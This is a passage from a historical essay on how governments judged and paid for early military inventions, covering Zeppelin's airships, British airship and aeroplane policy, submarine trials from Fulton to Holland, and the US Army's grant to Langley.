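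On 16 December 1894 Berg won a German government contract for a second airship, with Schwarz as designer. Schwarz made it almost identical to the first. The Prussian Airship Battalion provided a hangar and had a pressure-relief valve fitted before the trials. When Schwarz died in January 1897, Berg, tired of delays and evasions, suspected that he had fled to Paris to sell the secret and demanded proof of the death. The ship rose in Berlin that autumn, but according to EBSCO's *Zeppelin Completes the First Flying Dirigible*, gas leaked from the hull and the flight ended in a crash.

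Russia had the most sensible arrangement, since it let the inventor pay for his own trial and learned that the design failed. Prussia seems to have been wrong to accept the design, though the mistake probably cost it little because Berg had put so much of his own money into the ship. Schwarz and Berg kept the Russian work secret, so the Prussians may not have known about the earlier failure. But any officer of the Airship Battalion understood that gas expands as a balloon climbs, and could have asked where the expanding gas would go.

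Dooley suspects that Prussia rejected Zeppelin's proposal partly because Schwarz offered a smaller and quicker test of the same idea, and partly to restrain Zeppelin, an outspoken general from Württemberg. If the rejection came in July 1894, five months before Berg's contract, the argument about Schwarz is weak. The dislike of Zeppelin was real and may have contributed to the rejection.

### Six million marks from the public

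For ten years Zeppelin paid for his airships mainly from private sources. After he lectured to an association of German engineers in 1896, it publicly appealed for funds, and he put up more than half of his company's capital himself. The company collapsed after LZ 1's third flight, when shareholders would give no more and the government would not invest. He funded LZ 2 with 124,000 marks from a lottery authorised by the King of Württemberg, 50,000 marks from Prussia and a mortgage on his wife's estates. In January 1906 both its engines failed on its only flight, and a storm wrecked it that night.

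LZ 3 flew well in October 1906 and changed the government's attitude. The Reichstag, the German parliament, voted Zeppelin 500,000 marks. The government agreed to buy an airship if it could stay up for 24 hours, a condition much like the one the US Army would soon set the Wright brothers. LZ 3 could not carry enough fuel, so Zeppelin built LZ 4 for the trial. On 5 August 1908, engine trouble forced LZ 4 down at Echterdingen, near Stuttgart, partway through the trial. A storm tore it loose, and it hit a tree and burned.

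The airship had failed the government's test. But Zeppelin's flights had made him a national hero, and the German public sent him more than six million marks, twelve times what the Reichstag had voted. In November LZ 3 carried the crown prince for 80 km. Two days later the government accepted the ship, although Zeppelin had built LZ 4 because LZ 3 could not meet the 24-hour condition. The next day the Kaiser came to Lake Constance and gave Zeppelin Prussia's highest decoration. The army also took LZ 5, which flew for more than 24 hours in 1909 but hit a tree at the end of the flight. A storm wrecked it the following April.

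The donors had seen airships pass over their towns, so they had good evidence that airships could fly. But the War Ministry's main objection had been about whether airships would be worth their cost in war, and the donors had no better evidence on that than the ministry did. Once the money arrived, officials largely stopped pressing the question. Fuhrmann writes that before 1914 almost every large German city had built an airship hangar or considered building one, for fear of being left out of the coming network.

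Civil flights did not show how airships would perform in military service, because pleasure flights could wait for good weather and military flights often could not. Zeppelin's passenger company made 1,588 flights before August 1914 without killing a passenger, which would seem to satisfy the ministry's old condition. The navy, however, lost its first two Zeppelins and 42 men within six weeks in 1913.

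The commission's members criticised the arrangements for landing and anchoring on the day they met Zeppelin, and Stahl's list supports this criticism. The first 19 Zeppelins all flew before the war, and accidents, storms and fires destroyed 12 of them. Nine of those 12 were on the ground at the time, many of them moored after a forced landing or being moved in or out of a hangar.

### The British decision of 1909

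Zeppelin's flights of 1908 worried the British government, which gave the question to the Committee of Imperial Defence, a body of ministers and service chiefs that advised the prime minister. On 28 January 1909 its sub-committee recommended spending £35,000 on a rigid airship for the navy and £10,000 on army airships. It also recommended that the army stop its own work on aeroplanes, on which it had spent about £2,500.

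The evidence on aeroplanes was mixed. The army's machine, which the showman Samuel Cody had built at Farnborough, had flown for 27 seconds in October 1908 and crashed. But one of the sub-committee's witnesses, the car manufacturer Charles Rolls, had flown as a passenger with Wilbur Wright in France, where Wright flew for two hours and twenty minutes on 31 December. The Zeppelin that the sub-committee wanted to match had flown for 12 hours in July and burned in August.

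Given that evidence, putting airships first was reasonable. An airship could already carry a crew and a radio for half a day, while the best aeroplane carried one passenger. Stopping the aeroplane work is hard to justify. It cost about an eighteenth of the sum that the sub-committee was ready to spend on airships, and by January 1909 aeroplanes had been shown to fly. Under the rule p × V > C, it was the easiest of the three projects to approve. The sub-committee's best defence is that private builders were improving aeroplanes at their own expense and the army could buy one later, but this only justifies dropping Cody's machine and buying a Wright instead.

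The government was already softening its position in May. Hansard (1909) records that the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, assigned the "investigation and provision" of aeroplanes to the War Office. He also announced a scientific committee under the physicist Lord Rayleigh to advise both services and oversee experiments at the National Physical Laboratory.

Richard Haldane, the war secretary, defended the whole policy in the Commons on 2 August, eight days after Louis Blériot flew the Channel. According to Hansard (1909), he said that with 200 of the best existing aeroplanes the army "should not be one bit further on". He argued that aeroplanes flew too low, and that a pilot on something like a bicycle seat above a battalion of marksmen was in a "very disagreeable" position. He said Britain's lag did not much concern him, because nobody could keep a flying machine secret for long, and Britain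 had also started late on submarines but now led the world in them.

Haldane's comparison favoured his case because it used figures from different years. He compared the £78,000 that Britain would spend in the current year with the £47,000 that France and the £107,000 that Germany had spent in the previous year, when Britain had spent £5,270. Another MP pointed out that the German total left out sheds, and Haldane said that he could not answer for that.

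His description of the aeroplane was fair, but it quickly went out of date. At the end of August, aeroplanes flew for a week before large crowds at Reims, and two German observers wrote to the Prussian war minister at once. In their letter, *Transkription eines Briefes von Eschenbach und v. Pustau an den Kriegsminister*, Eschenbach and Pustau (1909) admitted that Germans had until then regarded the aeroplane merely as an interesting piece of sporting equipment. The highest flight at Reims reached about 155 metres, and in January 1910 Hubert Latham climbed past 1,000 metres.

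In November 1911 Asquith asked for another review, and Haldane took the chair. The sub-committee's report of February 1912, reprinted in *Birth of British Military Aviation*, set out a plan for a Flying Corps with a central school and seven aeroplane squadrons for the army. The plan reversed the ranking of 1909 after just over three years, in time for Britain's entry into the war in 1914.

### The Mayfly

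In 1909 Haldane told the Commons that the shipbuilder Vickers, working with the Admiralty, would build an airship at least as large as a Zeppelin, and that he hoped for a practical result by the next spring. The £35,000 airship, nicknamed the Mayfly, came out in May 1911, more than a year late, and was too heavy to fly. The builders removed the keel to save weight, although Hartley Pratt, a draughtsman at Vickers, had warned that this would leave the hull too weak. On 24 September 1911, before the ship had ever flown, a gust caught it as a handling party drew it from its shed, and it broke in two.

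The engineers had put this dilemma to Zeppelin twenty years earlier, and Vickers' designers faced it without his experience. The sub-committee's mistake was to plan for one ship. Of Zeppelin's first four airships, which had taken him eight years, only LZ 3 could be called a success. If each ship has a one in four chance of success, a navy that builds four has about a two in three chance of at least one success. Four ships at £35,000 each would have cost £140,000, and if that was too much, the navy would have done better to start with something smaller. Instead, the Admiralty stopped work on rigid airships after the accident. It ordered another in 1913, which first flew in November 1916.

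### The record in the war

In August 1914 the German army sent its Zeppelins over the front in daylight, and ground fire brought down four of them within the first month. One had bombed Liège from low altitude and killed nine civilians. Haldane had argued against aeroplanes because of the danger from marksmen, but an airship's 150-metre hull was a much easier target.

The army and navy then turned to bombing Britain by night, in about 50 raids that killed 557 people and did about £1.5 million of damage. Some 30 of the airships used were shot down or wrecked. At the £35,000 budgeted for the Mayfly, 30 airships would have cost over £1 million, and the wartime ships were bigger and more expensive. The lost ships therefore probably cost Germany more than the damage from the raids, before counting hangars, gas and trained crews.

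The German History in Documents and Images commentary on *The Construction of the First Zeppelin in 1889/90 (Retrospective account, 1938)* concludes that the bombing did little but kill civilians and damage Germany's reputation in neutral countries, but it leaves out the British response. By the end of 1916 Britain was keeping some 17,000 men and 12 squadrons at home for air defence, and factories lost hours of work to the alarms. Both effects helped Germany, but aeroplanes could have produced them too, and from 1917 German aeroplanes did much of the bombing.

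Airship losses were very high over the whole war. Stahl's list covers 62 Zeppelins numbered from LZ 20 to LZ 82. Enemies destroyed 28 of them, accidents, weather and fire destroyed another 18, and the Germans dismantled the other 16. The German army gave up its airships in 1917.

The German navy kept its airships until the end of the war, mainly for scouting. They flew about 1,000 patrols over the North Sea, and far fewer raids. They could stay out for a day or more, which no aeroplane could, but fog often blinded their crews, who also made mistakes. On 19 August 1916 a Zeppelin's crew wrongly reported battleships in a force of British cruisers and destroyers, and the German fleet turned to chase it, away from the main British fleet. The British navy built more than 200 small non-rigid airships, largely to look for submarines. So the sub-committee of 1909 had been right that the navy would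 get more from airships than the army, and right to keep the non-rigid type.

### What a committee adds

An extra committee member, like the second reader of inventors' letters, helps only by making different mistakes from the others. If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a design and vote independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them defer to the fifth, the committee will be right only 70% of the time, though its unanimous verdict will look much more reliable. The Prussian commission's July vote was close to the second case. The members had praised the design in March, then changed their minds together after reading one man's report that few of them could check.

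The vote may still have been right, since Müller-Breslau was the person best placed to judge the frame. But the Kaiser's ministers had one structural engineer's opinion, not a commission's. They could have got a second opinion by sending the calculations to another engineer who had not seen Müller-Breslau's.

Committees did better on questions their members had met before. Balloonists knew what wind does to a large gas bag on the ground, and the Prussian members raised that danger at their first meeting. Nobody on either committee had experience of how fast engines or aeroplanes would improve. LZ 2 came only five years after LZ 1 and had the same length and gas capacity, but it had 170 horsepower instead of about 30. An expert opinion on whether an airship could make headway in a wind was therefore reliable for a few years at most. Rayleigh's committee had an advantage here because it could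 run experiments in the laboratory's wind tunnel and revise its advice as results came in.

A committee can also help its readers by stating what would change its verdict. Haldane came close to doing this when he told the Commons that aeroplanes would have to fly much higher before they could be used in war. Latham's flight five months later showed that aeroplanes were starting to fly higher, and anyone at the War Office could have compared it with Haldane's statement. The chancellor who looked up the old airship verdict in 1900 had no such test to apply, because the verdict only listed defects in a ship that nobody had built.

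## Trials of prototypes: submarines, 1797 to 1914

The Prussian commission judged Zeppelin's airship train from drawings. A small submarine cost much less than an airship, so its inventor could often dive in a harbour in front of officials. Such a trial was better evidence than a drawing or one engineer's opinion, but it did not prove that the boat could find and sink a ship at sea. Navies needed about a century to get submarines that could, and several of them bought boats in the meantime.

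### Robert Fulton's Nautilus

Robert Fulton, an American painter who had become a canal engineer, offered the French government a submarine in December 1797. France was at war with Britain and had the weaker navy. Fulton proposed to pass beneath an anchored warship, fix a line to its hull and draw an explosive charge against the bottom. The navy minister refused. A new minister appointed a technical board in 1798, which recommended building the boat. In October Fulton offered terms that left nearly all the financial risk with him, but the government refused again. It would have paid him 500,000 francs on hearing that he had destroyed an English ship of the line, and a further sum for each ship he sank, according to its number of guns.

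The French government's refusal of Fulton's submarine proposal is hard to defend on financial grounds alone, since failure would have cost the treasury almost nothing. But Fulton had also asked for French naval rank because he feared that the British would treat him as a pirate. Granting it would have risked reprisals against French prisoners in British hands.

In 1800 another minister let Fulton build the Nautilus, which was about 21 feet long. Her crew of three submerged her by letting water into a hollow keel. On 29 July she dived in 25 feet of water at Rouen, first for 5 minutes and then for 17. At Le Havre two men turning a hand-cranked screw moved her 60 fathoms in four minutes, a little under one knot. That September Fulton tried to approach two English brigs off the Normandy coast, but they sailed away before he got close. At Brest the next summer he stayed at 25 feet for an hour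 with three companions, and on another dive compressed air from a copper globe let them stay under for more than four hours. He also blew up an anchored 40-foot sloop with about 20 pounds of powder.

Bonaparte then asked to see the boat. Fulton replied that it had leaked badly, so he had taken it apart and sold the ironwork. He also refused to show his drawings to a committee of engineers, because the secret might reach the enemy and the invention was his property. The French had witnesses to the sloop's destruction, but they had no boat or plans to examine, and the one attempt on enemy ships had failed for lack of speed. Bonaparte was reasonable to drop the scheme on that evidence.

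The British were more interested. In June 1803 the Admiralty sent its admirals a secret warning about Fulton, and ministers had already given an agent £800 to bring him to England. Fulton wanted £10,000 for leaving France and £100,000 for the invention. The foreign secretary replied that he could not pay such sums before the invention was tested, but promised to treat Fulton generously. Fulton came to England in the spring of 1804.

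A commission of five, including the chemist Henry Cavendish and the engineer John Rennie, then reviewed the submarine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944), the commissioners never met Fulton and knew only that the papers came from a "Mr Francis". They thought that someone might be able to build the boat, but that nobody could use it to advantage. Fulton himself advised Britain against building it, because a submarine helped weak navies against strong ones. He suggested attacking the French invasion fleet at Boulogne from rowing boats, with floating charges that he called torpedoes. In July the prime minister, William Pitt, signed a contract with these terms:

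- £200 a month while Fulton worked for the government;
- up to £7,000 for apparatus, and the use of the royal dockyards;
- £40,000 once he had destroyed a decked enemy vessel, if commissioners agreed that the method would work against the enemy's fleets;
- the same £40,000 if the government dropped the scheme, but a majority of commissioners found it practicable and better than existing methods;
- half the value of any ships destroyed while he directed the work, and a quarter if others carried it on, for up to 14 years.

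### The Dorothea and the ships at Boulogne

Fulton's torpedo was a copper case of gunpowder with a clockwork lock, hung below a float. A boat crew dropped two of them, joined by a long line, upstream of an anchored ship. The line was supposed to catch on the anchor cable so the tide would swing the charges under the hull. For the main attack of October 1804, the navy used much larger "coffers", lead-lined boxes 21 feet long that held about 40 barrels of powder and weighed two tons.

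The table follows the U.S. Naval Institute's account except for the date of the Dorothea trial. The Institute dates the trial to September 1805, but Fulton changed his design after the failures of 1 October, so the usual date of 15 October must be right.

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 1804 | gunboats at Boulogne | at most a broken spar |
| 2 October 1804 | about 150 vessels at Boulogne | one small vessel blown up, with 21 of her crew |
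| 8 December 1804 | a fort on piles at Calais | negligible damage |
| 30 September 1805 | gunboats at Boulogne | no ship damaged |
| 1 October 1805 | two gun brigs | charges exploded, both brigs survived |
| 15 October 1805 | the empty brig Dorothea, off Walmer | broken in two |
| 27 October 1805 | a brig at Boulogne | charge exploded, brig unharmed |
| November 1805 | gun brigs at Boulogne | charges exploded harmlessly |

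After the failures of 1 October, Fulton tested a torpedo in a tub of brine and concluded that the charges had floated too high and the line had not pulled them under the hull. He corrected both faults and asked for a ship to demonstrate on. Captain Owen, whose frigate had taken part in the raids, thought so little of the weapon that he offered to stay aboard the target brig, the Dorothea. Two eight-oared boats dropped the charges, one of which held 170 pounds of powder, past her bow. Fifteen minutes later the explosion lifted the brig and broke her in half, and within a minute only floating fragments remained.

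The trial proved Owen wrong by showing that a charge of that size could destroy a ship. It gave much weaker evidence about how an attack would go, because the Dorothea had no crew to shoot at the boats and Fulton knew her depth beforehand. Meanwhile, the French had begun mooring small boats ahead of their gunboats to catch anything the tide brought down. By November their brigs were moored with two bow anchors, and the second cable stopped the charges before they reached the hull.

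Suppose a successful attack needed five things to go right. The boats had to get close, the line had to catch the cable, the tide had to carry the charge under the ship, the lock had to fire, and the explosion had to break the hull. If each had an independent 70% chance, to use an invented figure, the attack had a 17% chance of success. If the Dorothea demonstration made the last two certain, the chance rose to 34%. A demonstration could therefore be completely convincing and still leave the weapon likely to fail. The war secretary, Lord Castlereagh, understood this better than Fulton did. In a letter to Nelson later that month, he accepted the weapon's power but warned that its success would depend on how the enemy's ships were positioned.

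The British victory at Trafalgar on 21 October 1805 removed most of the threat from France. Pitt died in January 1806, and the new ministers wanted neither the submarine nor the torpedo. Fulton asked for his £40,000 and hinted that he would give the invention to other countries. Arbitrators refused him that sum but let him keep £5,000 in salary and the £10,000 that ministers had granted him after the first attack on Boulogne. With £11,353 for apparatus, Britain had spent about £26,000, roughly a quarter of what Fulton reckoned a first-rate battleship cost.

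The payment to Fulton was a fair price for trying to burn an invasion fleet that the navy could not otherwise reach. It was probably too much to pay just to keep him from working for the French, since he admitted to the prime minister in 1806 that they had always thought his experiments more curious than useful. Admiral Lord St Vincent called Pitt "the greatest fool that ever existed" for encouraging a kind of war that, if it succeeded, would deprive Britain of its command of the sea.

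Fulton's weapons first underwent a controlled test in New York in 1810, when the US Navy invited him to attack the brig Argus. Commodore John Rodgers hung nets and heavy spars around her, and Fulton's boats could not get a charge near the hull. The United States was the third country to try his weapons and the first to defend the target.

### Stability, power and aim

Submarine inventors had three technical problems to solve, and until the 1890s nobody had solved all of them in one boat. The first was keeping the boat level. When a ship on the surface dips her bow, the bow pushes aside more water and the sea lifts it back. A submerged boat already displaces all the water she can, so only her own weight, hanging below the centre of her buoyancy, brings her level again. That force is weak. Take a boat of 160 tons and 100 feet whose centre of gravity lies six inches below her centre of buoyancy:

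- Turning force that resists a tilt: 160 tons × 0.5 feet = 80 ton-feet, multiplied by the sine of the angle.
- A 12-stone man who walks 30 feet forward adds 0.075 tons × 30 feet = 2.25 ton-feet, which tilts the boat by about 1.6 degrees.
- An 840-pound torpedo that leaves a tube 40 feet from the middle removes 0.375 tons × 40 feet = 15 ton-feet, which tilts her by about 11 degrees and leaves one end almost 19 feet lower than the other.

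Loose water in a half-full tank makes a submarine's tilt worse by running to the low end. The crew can correct the tilt by pumping water or using the horizontal rudders, but only if they act quickly and the boat is moving. The American inventor John Holland patented one remedy, a device that automatically let in water to replace the weight of a fired torpedo.

The second problem was power. Fulton's men could crank the Nautilus at one or two knots, too slowly to catch anything under way. Steam engines needed air for their fires. In 1879 George Garrett, an English clergyman, built a steam submarine called Resurgam. Its crew raised a full head of steam, shut the fire door and chimney, and ran for about two miles on the heat left in the boiler. The practical answer was an electric motor fed by lead-acid batteries, which became compact enough after 1880, according to *The Royal Navy's First Submarines*,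 a 1974 article in the Journal of Naval Engineering. Even then a boat needed a second engine to recharge the batteries at sea.

Aiming was the last problem to be solved. The self-propelled Whitehead torpedo let a submarine attack from a distance, but the crew still had to see the target. Holland's boat of the late 1890s had small windows in its conning tower and no periscope. It had to rise every two or three hundred yards so the crew could take a bearing, and they could point it at a ship only when part of it was above water. The French boats had a periscope, but moisture condensed on it and the crew could not see through it. Good periscopes appeared only around 1905, when German optical firms began working on them.

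### Nordenfelt's customers and the French experiments

Torsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish arms manufacturer, employed Garrett and sold steam submarines before anyone had solved the first two problems. Greece bought a 64-foot boat that ran her trials in September 1885. Turkey then bought two 100-foot boats, and Russia bought a fourth, built in 1887, which was wrecked on the way there. Observers at the time called the trials satisfactory. According to the Royal Navy's official history of its submarine designs, reproduced in RN Subs' *Introduction*, they were misled because the boats were fast and manageable near the surface, with part of the hull still showing, but failed completely when fully submerged because they lacked stability.

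Greece and Turkey made false acceptances, since a ten-minute run at a fixed depth would have exposed the fault. Turkey also seems to have been responding to the rival argument, because Greece, its likely enemy, already had a boat. The Greek order was evidence that Greek officials believed in the design, but they had no better test results than the Turks. Russia may have done better. Some accounts report that it refused to pay for the wrecked boat, in which case the terms of sale protected it from its mistake.

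The French navy took longer over the problem and paid for the failures itself. In 1886 Admiral Aube, the navy minister, ordered the Gymnote, an unarmed electric boat of only 30 tons. She first ran in September 1888 and pitched badly, and engineers were still trying different shapes and positions for her diving rudders in 1894. In 1890, while that work was still going on, the navy ordered the Gustave Zédé, almost nine times as heavy. She was launched in June 1893 and failed in almost every respect, but several years of alterations made her serviceable. During manoeuvres in July 1901, she hit the battleship Charles Martel with a dummy torpedo as the squadron left Ajaccio. This was a much harder test than the attack on the Dorothea, which was anchored and empty, because the Charles Martel was moving and had a crew aboard.

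In 1896 France held a submarine design competition open to French and foreign entrants. The winner, Maxime Laubeuf's Narval, ran on steam at the surface and on batteries underwater. She took at least 15 minutes to dive, and her crew suffered from exhaustion and nausea, but she could recharge her batteries at sea. This sequence of prototypes was sensible for a country that expected to fight a stronger navy. The Gymnote was a cheap way to learn about stability, and the French would probably have saved money by learning more from her before building the Gustave Zédé.

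### How the United States bought the Holland

The US Navy asked for submarine designs in 1888. Cramp, a shipbuilding firm, offered to build either a Nordenfelt boat or one by Holland, who had been experimenting since the 1870s. Nordenfelt tried to keep his boats level and push them down with vertical screws. Holland kept his boats slightly buoyant and steered them down at an angle with horizontal rudders, which worked much better. The administration changed in 1889 before the navy had placed a contract, and the project lapsed.

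The navy ranked its requirements in this order: safety, ease and certainty of action when submerged, surface speed, submerged speed, endurance, offensive power, stability, and visibility of the target. It is unclear whether the list dates from 1888 or from the second competition in 1893. Problems with stability and aim had helped defeat earlier boats, yet stability and visibility came last, though the second requirement partly overlaps with stability. A judge who followed the ranking strictly could have chosen a fast boat whose crew could not see the target.

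In March 1893 the government set aside $200,000 and advertised again. After more delays it signed a contract in 1895 with Holland's new company for the Plunger, an 85-foot boat with steam engines for use on the surface. She was launched in August 1897 but never completed, because designs had advanced in those two years. The company offered to refund everything the government had paid in exchange for a contract for a newer boat. It had already built that boat, the Holland, as a private venture. She was 54 feet long, with a petrol engine and an electric motor.

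A board of naval officers tested the submarine Holland off Long Island on 6 November 1899. She ran a mile under water in nine minutes, surfaced, and within ten seconds fired a torpedo that passed 25 feet from a stake nearly 400 feet away. The navy's observer, Chief Engineer John Lowe, wanted the government to buy her at once, before her secrets left the country, and to build fifty more to protect New York. The trial was not enough evidence to justify a fleet of fifty, because the stake was stationary and undefended, like the Dorothea, the brig Robert Fulton blew up in 1805. It did show that one boat could dive, hold her depth, surface and fire, which no Nordenfelt submarine had managed.

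On 19 January 1900 the navy's Board on Construction voted 4 to 1 against buying the Holland. The company had asked $165,000 for her, or $170,000 each for two larger boats. The majority refused to discuss new contracts until the company had settled its debt over the Plunger, and thought it bad business to buy the small boat when larger and better ones cost nearly the same. They added that they were not criticising the Holland herself. The dissenter, Rear Admiral Philip Hichborn, the navy's chief constructor, wanted a boat for experiments and drill, and trusted the company to fix the Plunger at its own expense. This account comes from Army and Navy Journal articles reprinted in *1899*, a blog post by theleansubmariner.

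On 11 April the navy bought the Holland for $150,000, and the company deposited $90,000 as security for finishing the Plunger. The majority in the 4 to 1 vote had objected to the seller, and the final terms largely met that objection, so the vote is a weaker example of official blindness than people often suggest. The delay of less than three months saved $15,000 and secured the government's claim. Hichborn was also right about the boat, and his advice would have been better if war had broken out that spring.

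In June 1900 Congress authorised five submarines larger than the Holland, at up to $175,000 each, and the navy ordered six in August. In a night exercise off Newport in September, the Holland approached the battleship Kearsarge, and her crew claimed to have sunk the battleship. Three admirals still advised against more submarines at congressional hearings early in 1901.

### Five boats for Britain

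On 6 April 1900, five days before the American purchase, George Goschen told the Commons that the submarine was essentially a defensive weapon. He added that Britain would have to look elsewhere for a reply to it, because "one submarine boat cannot fight another" (Hansard). That was true in 1900, when submarine crews could barely see a battleship, but it was a poor reason not to own a submarine, since the navy would need one to practise against while it looked for the reply.

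Six months later, on 13 October 1900, the Admiralty told Holland's company that it intended to buy five boats. On 16 October the company's president, Isaac Rice, got permission for the shipbuilder Vickers to build them at Barrow. On 13 December the Admiralty wrote that it was ready to sign. RN Subs' *The Spindle Hull Types* reconstructs the order from letters that Vickers kept. On 14 December an MP asked whether the Admiralty had made any experiments with submarines or was going to, and its spokesman replied "I cannot say", according to Hansard (1900).

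According to the design history, Rice had won the order before any Admiralty official had inspected a boat of the type. Foreign naval experts had watched the Holland's trials on the Potomac that spring, so a British attaché may have seen her dive. But the Admiralty was ordering a larger design, and the first American example had only just been laid down. When an MP later asked why all five boats were of one type and from one firm, the reply was that only one type had been for sale and only one firm had the right to build it (Hansard, 1902).

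The Admiralty had better protection than Greece had when it bought from Nordenfelt, though the purchase looks equally rash. The company promised boats equal to the best it was making for the United States, and would pass on later improvements. The Admiralty would accept each boat only after it had dived satisfactorily. Each submarine cost £35,000, the same as the budget for the Mayfly airship, and the navy bought five. MPs complained that one or two would have been enough for an experiment. Five was probably the better choice, because the navy could train crews and run exercises while some boats were under repair.

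Vickers' staff recalled in 1925 that the steering and diving gear in the untested drawings had been impracticable and that they had redesigned both. Holland No. 1 nevertheless dived for the first time in February 1902 and went to sea in April, some months before the first of the American boats she was copied from. An American crew made 25 to 30 dives in her in the Irish Sea, and the Admiralty accepted her although she had not fired a torpedo in the trials. She and her sisters were poor sea boats, but in manoeuvres they repeatedly got within torpedo range of warships without being seen.

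By the 1905–06 programme the navy had ordered 40 submarines, all from Vickers. In 1910 the author Charles Domville-Fife judged the B class, which arrived around 1906, equal to any foreign submarine afloat, but he thought much less of the first five boats.

### Whether the admirals were blind

The design history calls the British delay reasonable, because before 1900 no boat had shown real promise except perhaps for coastal defence. It argues that experiments at home probably would not have put Britain much further ahead. As the Royal Navy's own history, it may favour the service, but the record of the Nordenfelt boats and the Gustave Zédé supports its conclusion. Other navies held the same view. In December 1899 a German engineer, Professor Busley, congratulated his country's navy on avoiding "costly and protracted experiments", and the German navy ordered no submarine until 1905.

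Documents collected by the historian Nicholas Lambert in *The Submarine Service, 1900–1918* (2001) also undermine the story that admirals failed to see the submarine's potential. They show that officials followed foreign boats closely and worried about what submarines would do to a country that depended on the sea. Those worries are the context for the "underhand" remark, which retellings date to either 1901 or 1902, usually without citing a letter or minute. The supposed speaker, Sir Arthur Wilson, was Controller of the Navy, the admiral in charge of building ships, until early 1901, so it was his permission that Rice obtained in October 1900. In a minute of January 1901, Wilson argued that submarine warfare was bound to harm a nation that imported its food by sea, and that Britain should do nothing to encourage it. St Vincent had made much the same argument about Fulton, and neither man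 thought the weapon would fail.

Defenders of the wait-and-buy policy tend to overlook its dependence on a foreign seller. In 1900 Britain could not buy from France, and Lowe had urged the United States to keep Holland's secrets at home. If Congress had agreed, or if the Plunger had bankrupted the company, the Admiralty would have had no seller and no experience. Building one unarmed boat of the Gymnote's size in the early 1890s would have been an inexpensive precaution. Britain lost little by not doing so, but mainly because a private American firm survived and was free to sell.

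### Submarines and merchant ships

By 1914 most navies had a roughly accurate view of what submarines could do. Britain had more than 70, the most of any country, and most officers accepted that submarines could defend a coast and threaten a blockading fleet. On 22 September one German submarine sank three old British cruisers in about an hour and a half, killing more than 1,400 men. The sinkings shocked the public, but navies had built submarines for this kind of attack.

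Far fewer people expected submarines to attack trade. Under the accepted rules of war, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search her and put the crew in safety before sinking her. Around the beginning of 1914, Admiral Fisher, who had retired as head of the navy in 1910, told Churchill, the First Lord of the Admiralty, that a submarine could not do this because it had no men to spare for a captured ship, no room for prisoners and no means of escorting a prize to port. It could only sink the ship, and Fisher expected Germany to do so. Churchill replied on 1 January that he did "not believe this would ever be done by a civilised Power." Senior officers agreed with him. That July, when Arthur Conan Doyle published a story in which a few submarines starved Britain into surrender, several admirals told the magazine that it was fanciful.

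The idea was more than a century old by then. Fulton had proposed to close the Thames to trade with submarine mines. In 1806 Captain Hamilton, one of the British arbitrators, objected that nobody would dare use weapons outside the laws of war, for fear of being hanged. Fulton replied that the enemy could threaten to hang a prisoner for every man Britain hanged.

Fisher considered what a submarine could physically do, while Churchill relied on what he thought a government would be willing to do. Churchill's argument had some merit. Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in February 1915, restricted the campaign later that year after American protests, and resumed it in full in February 1917. The United States declared war two months later. A German government more worried about war with the United States might have held back, as Churchill expected.

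But Churchill had to decide whether to prepare, and preparation could be worthwhile even if he thought the attack unlikely. If it would have saved £100 million in ships and cargoes, a modest figure beside the actual losses, then at one chance in a hundred the expected gain was £1 million, enough to pay for many staff studies and exercises with merchant convoys. The rule p × V > C, normally used to justify testing a doubtful machine, applies equally to a doubtful use of a machine that works. A trial of a prototype cannot reveal such a use, because the people running it choose a target they already have in mind. From the sloop at Brest to the battleship Kearsarge, the targets had been warships or stand-ins for them.

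Britain therefore began much of its work on detecting submarines, and all of its work on protecting trade from them, after the war had started. Germany had not prepared properly either. In May 1914 one of its officers calculated that a campaign against British trade would need 222 submarines, but Germany entered the war with fewer than 30. It built more, and in April 1917 its submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. About one in four of the large ships that left Britain for overseas that month did not come back. The Admiralty started running regular ocean convoys that summer.

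## Paying only for performance: Langley, the Wright brothers and the US Army, 1898 to 1909

In 1898, while the US Navy was still waiting for Holland's company to finish the Plunger, the US Army agreed to pay Samuel Langley to build an aeroplane. Langley was an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum and research body in Washington. The army gave him $50,000, but he never delivered a machine that flew. In 1908 the army signed a contract with the Wright brothers that required it to pay only after their machine had passed its trials.

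### Langley's $50,000

Langley had better evidence than most inventors. He had spent years measuring air forces on moving surfaces, and in 1896 two of his unmanned steam-powered models flew half a mile and three-quarters of a mile over the Potomac, according to the Air Force Historical Studies Office's *The United States Army Air Arm. April 1861 to April 1917* (1985). His friend Charles Walcott, the director of the US Geological Survey, took the idea to President McKinley in March 1898, when war with Spain looked likely. Army and navy officers examined the models and recommended a grant of $50,000. The Board of Ordnance and Fortification released half of it that November. Accounts differ on whether the Board released the rest within a month or waited until 1899 for signs of progress.

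The models proved that a machine heavier than air could fly under its own power. But they carried no pilot, and they were small. The full-size machine had a span of 48 feet, about 3.4 times that of the largest models. If Langley had simply enlarged a model in proportion, the result would have been:

- wing area: 3.4 × 3.4 = about 12 times as great
- weight: 3.4 × 3.4 × 3.4 = about 40 times as great
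- load on each square foot of wing: 40 ÷ 12 = about 3.4 times as great

Langley could avoid this only by making the frame lighter for its size, and therefore weaker. In *Story of Experiments in Mechanical Flight*, written before the grant, he described how the air had bent his models' wings out of shape. His staff turned the models upside down and spread sand over the wings to reproduce the load, and needed a year or more to make the wings stiff enough. Launching was just as difficult, and in late 1893 he made nine attempts without getting a model into the air.

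The problems with launching and weak wings returned in 1903. On 7 October a catapult on a houseboat launched the full-size machine with Charles Manly, Langley's engineer, on board. Part of the frame caught on the launching car, and the machine fell into the Potomac. On 8 December the rear wings collapsed before the machine had left the rail, and Manly fell into the icy river. Langley blamed the launching gear, but most authorities blame the wings, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*. Congressmen and newspapers ridiculed him, and the board refused him any more money. The army's observer, Major Macomb, thought a useful machine "on these lines" would still need years of work. The Wright brothers flew nine days after the second crash.

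The army had reasonable grounds for backing Langley in 1898, but it chose poor terms. The Chief Signal Officer paid the bills as Langley asked, and nobody made the money depend on an intermediate test with a man on board. A glider would have provided such a test, and the Wrights flew three gliders before they fitted an engine. An officer could also have asked how the pilot would land safely, since Langley's machine could land only on water and the pilot sat underneath it.

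### The letters of 1905

After Langley's failure, the board stopped paying for the development of flying machines. It then applied this rule to the Wright brothers, who had not asked for development money. Southern Methodist University has transcribed most of the correspondence, and *The True Story of the Wright Brothers' Contract* (Edwards 2002) prints the letter of 9 October.

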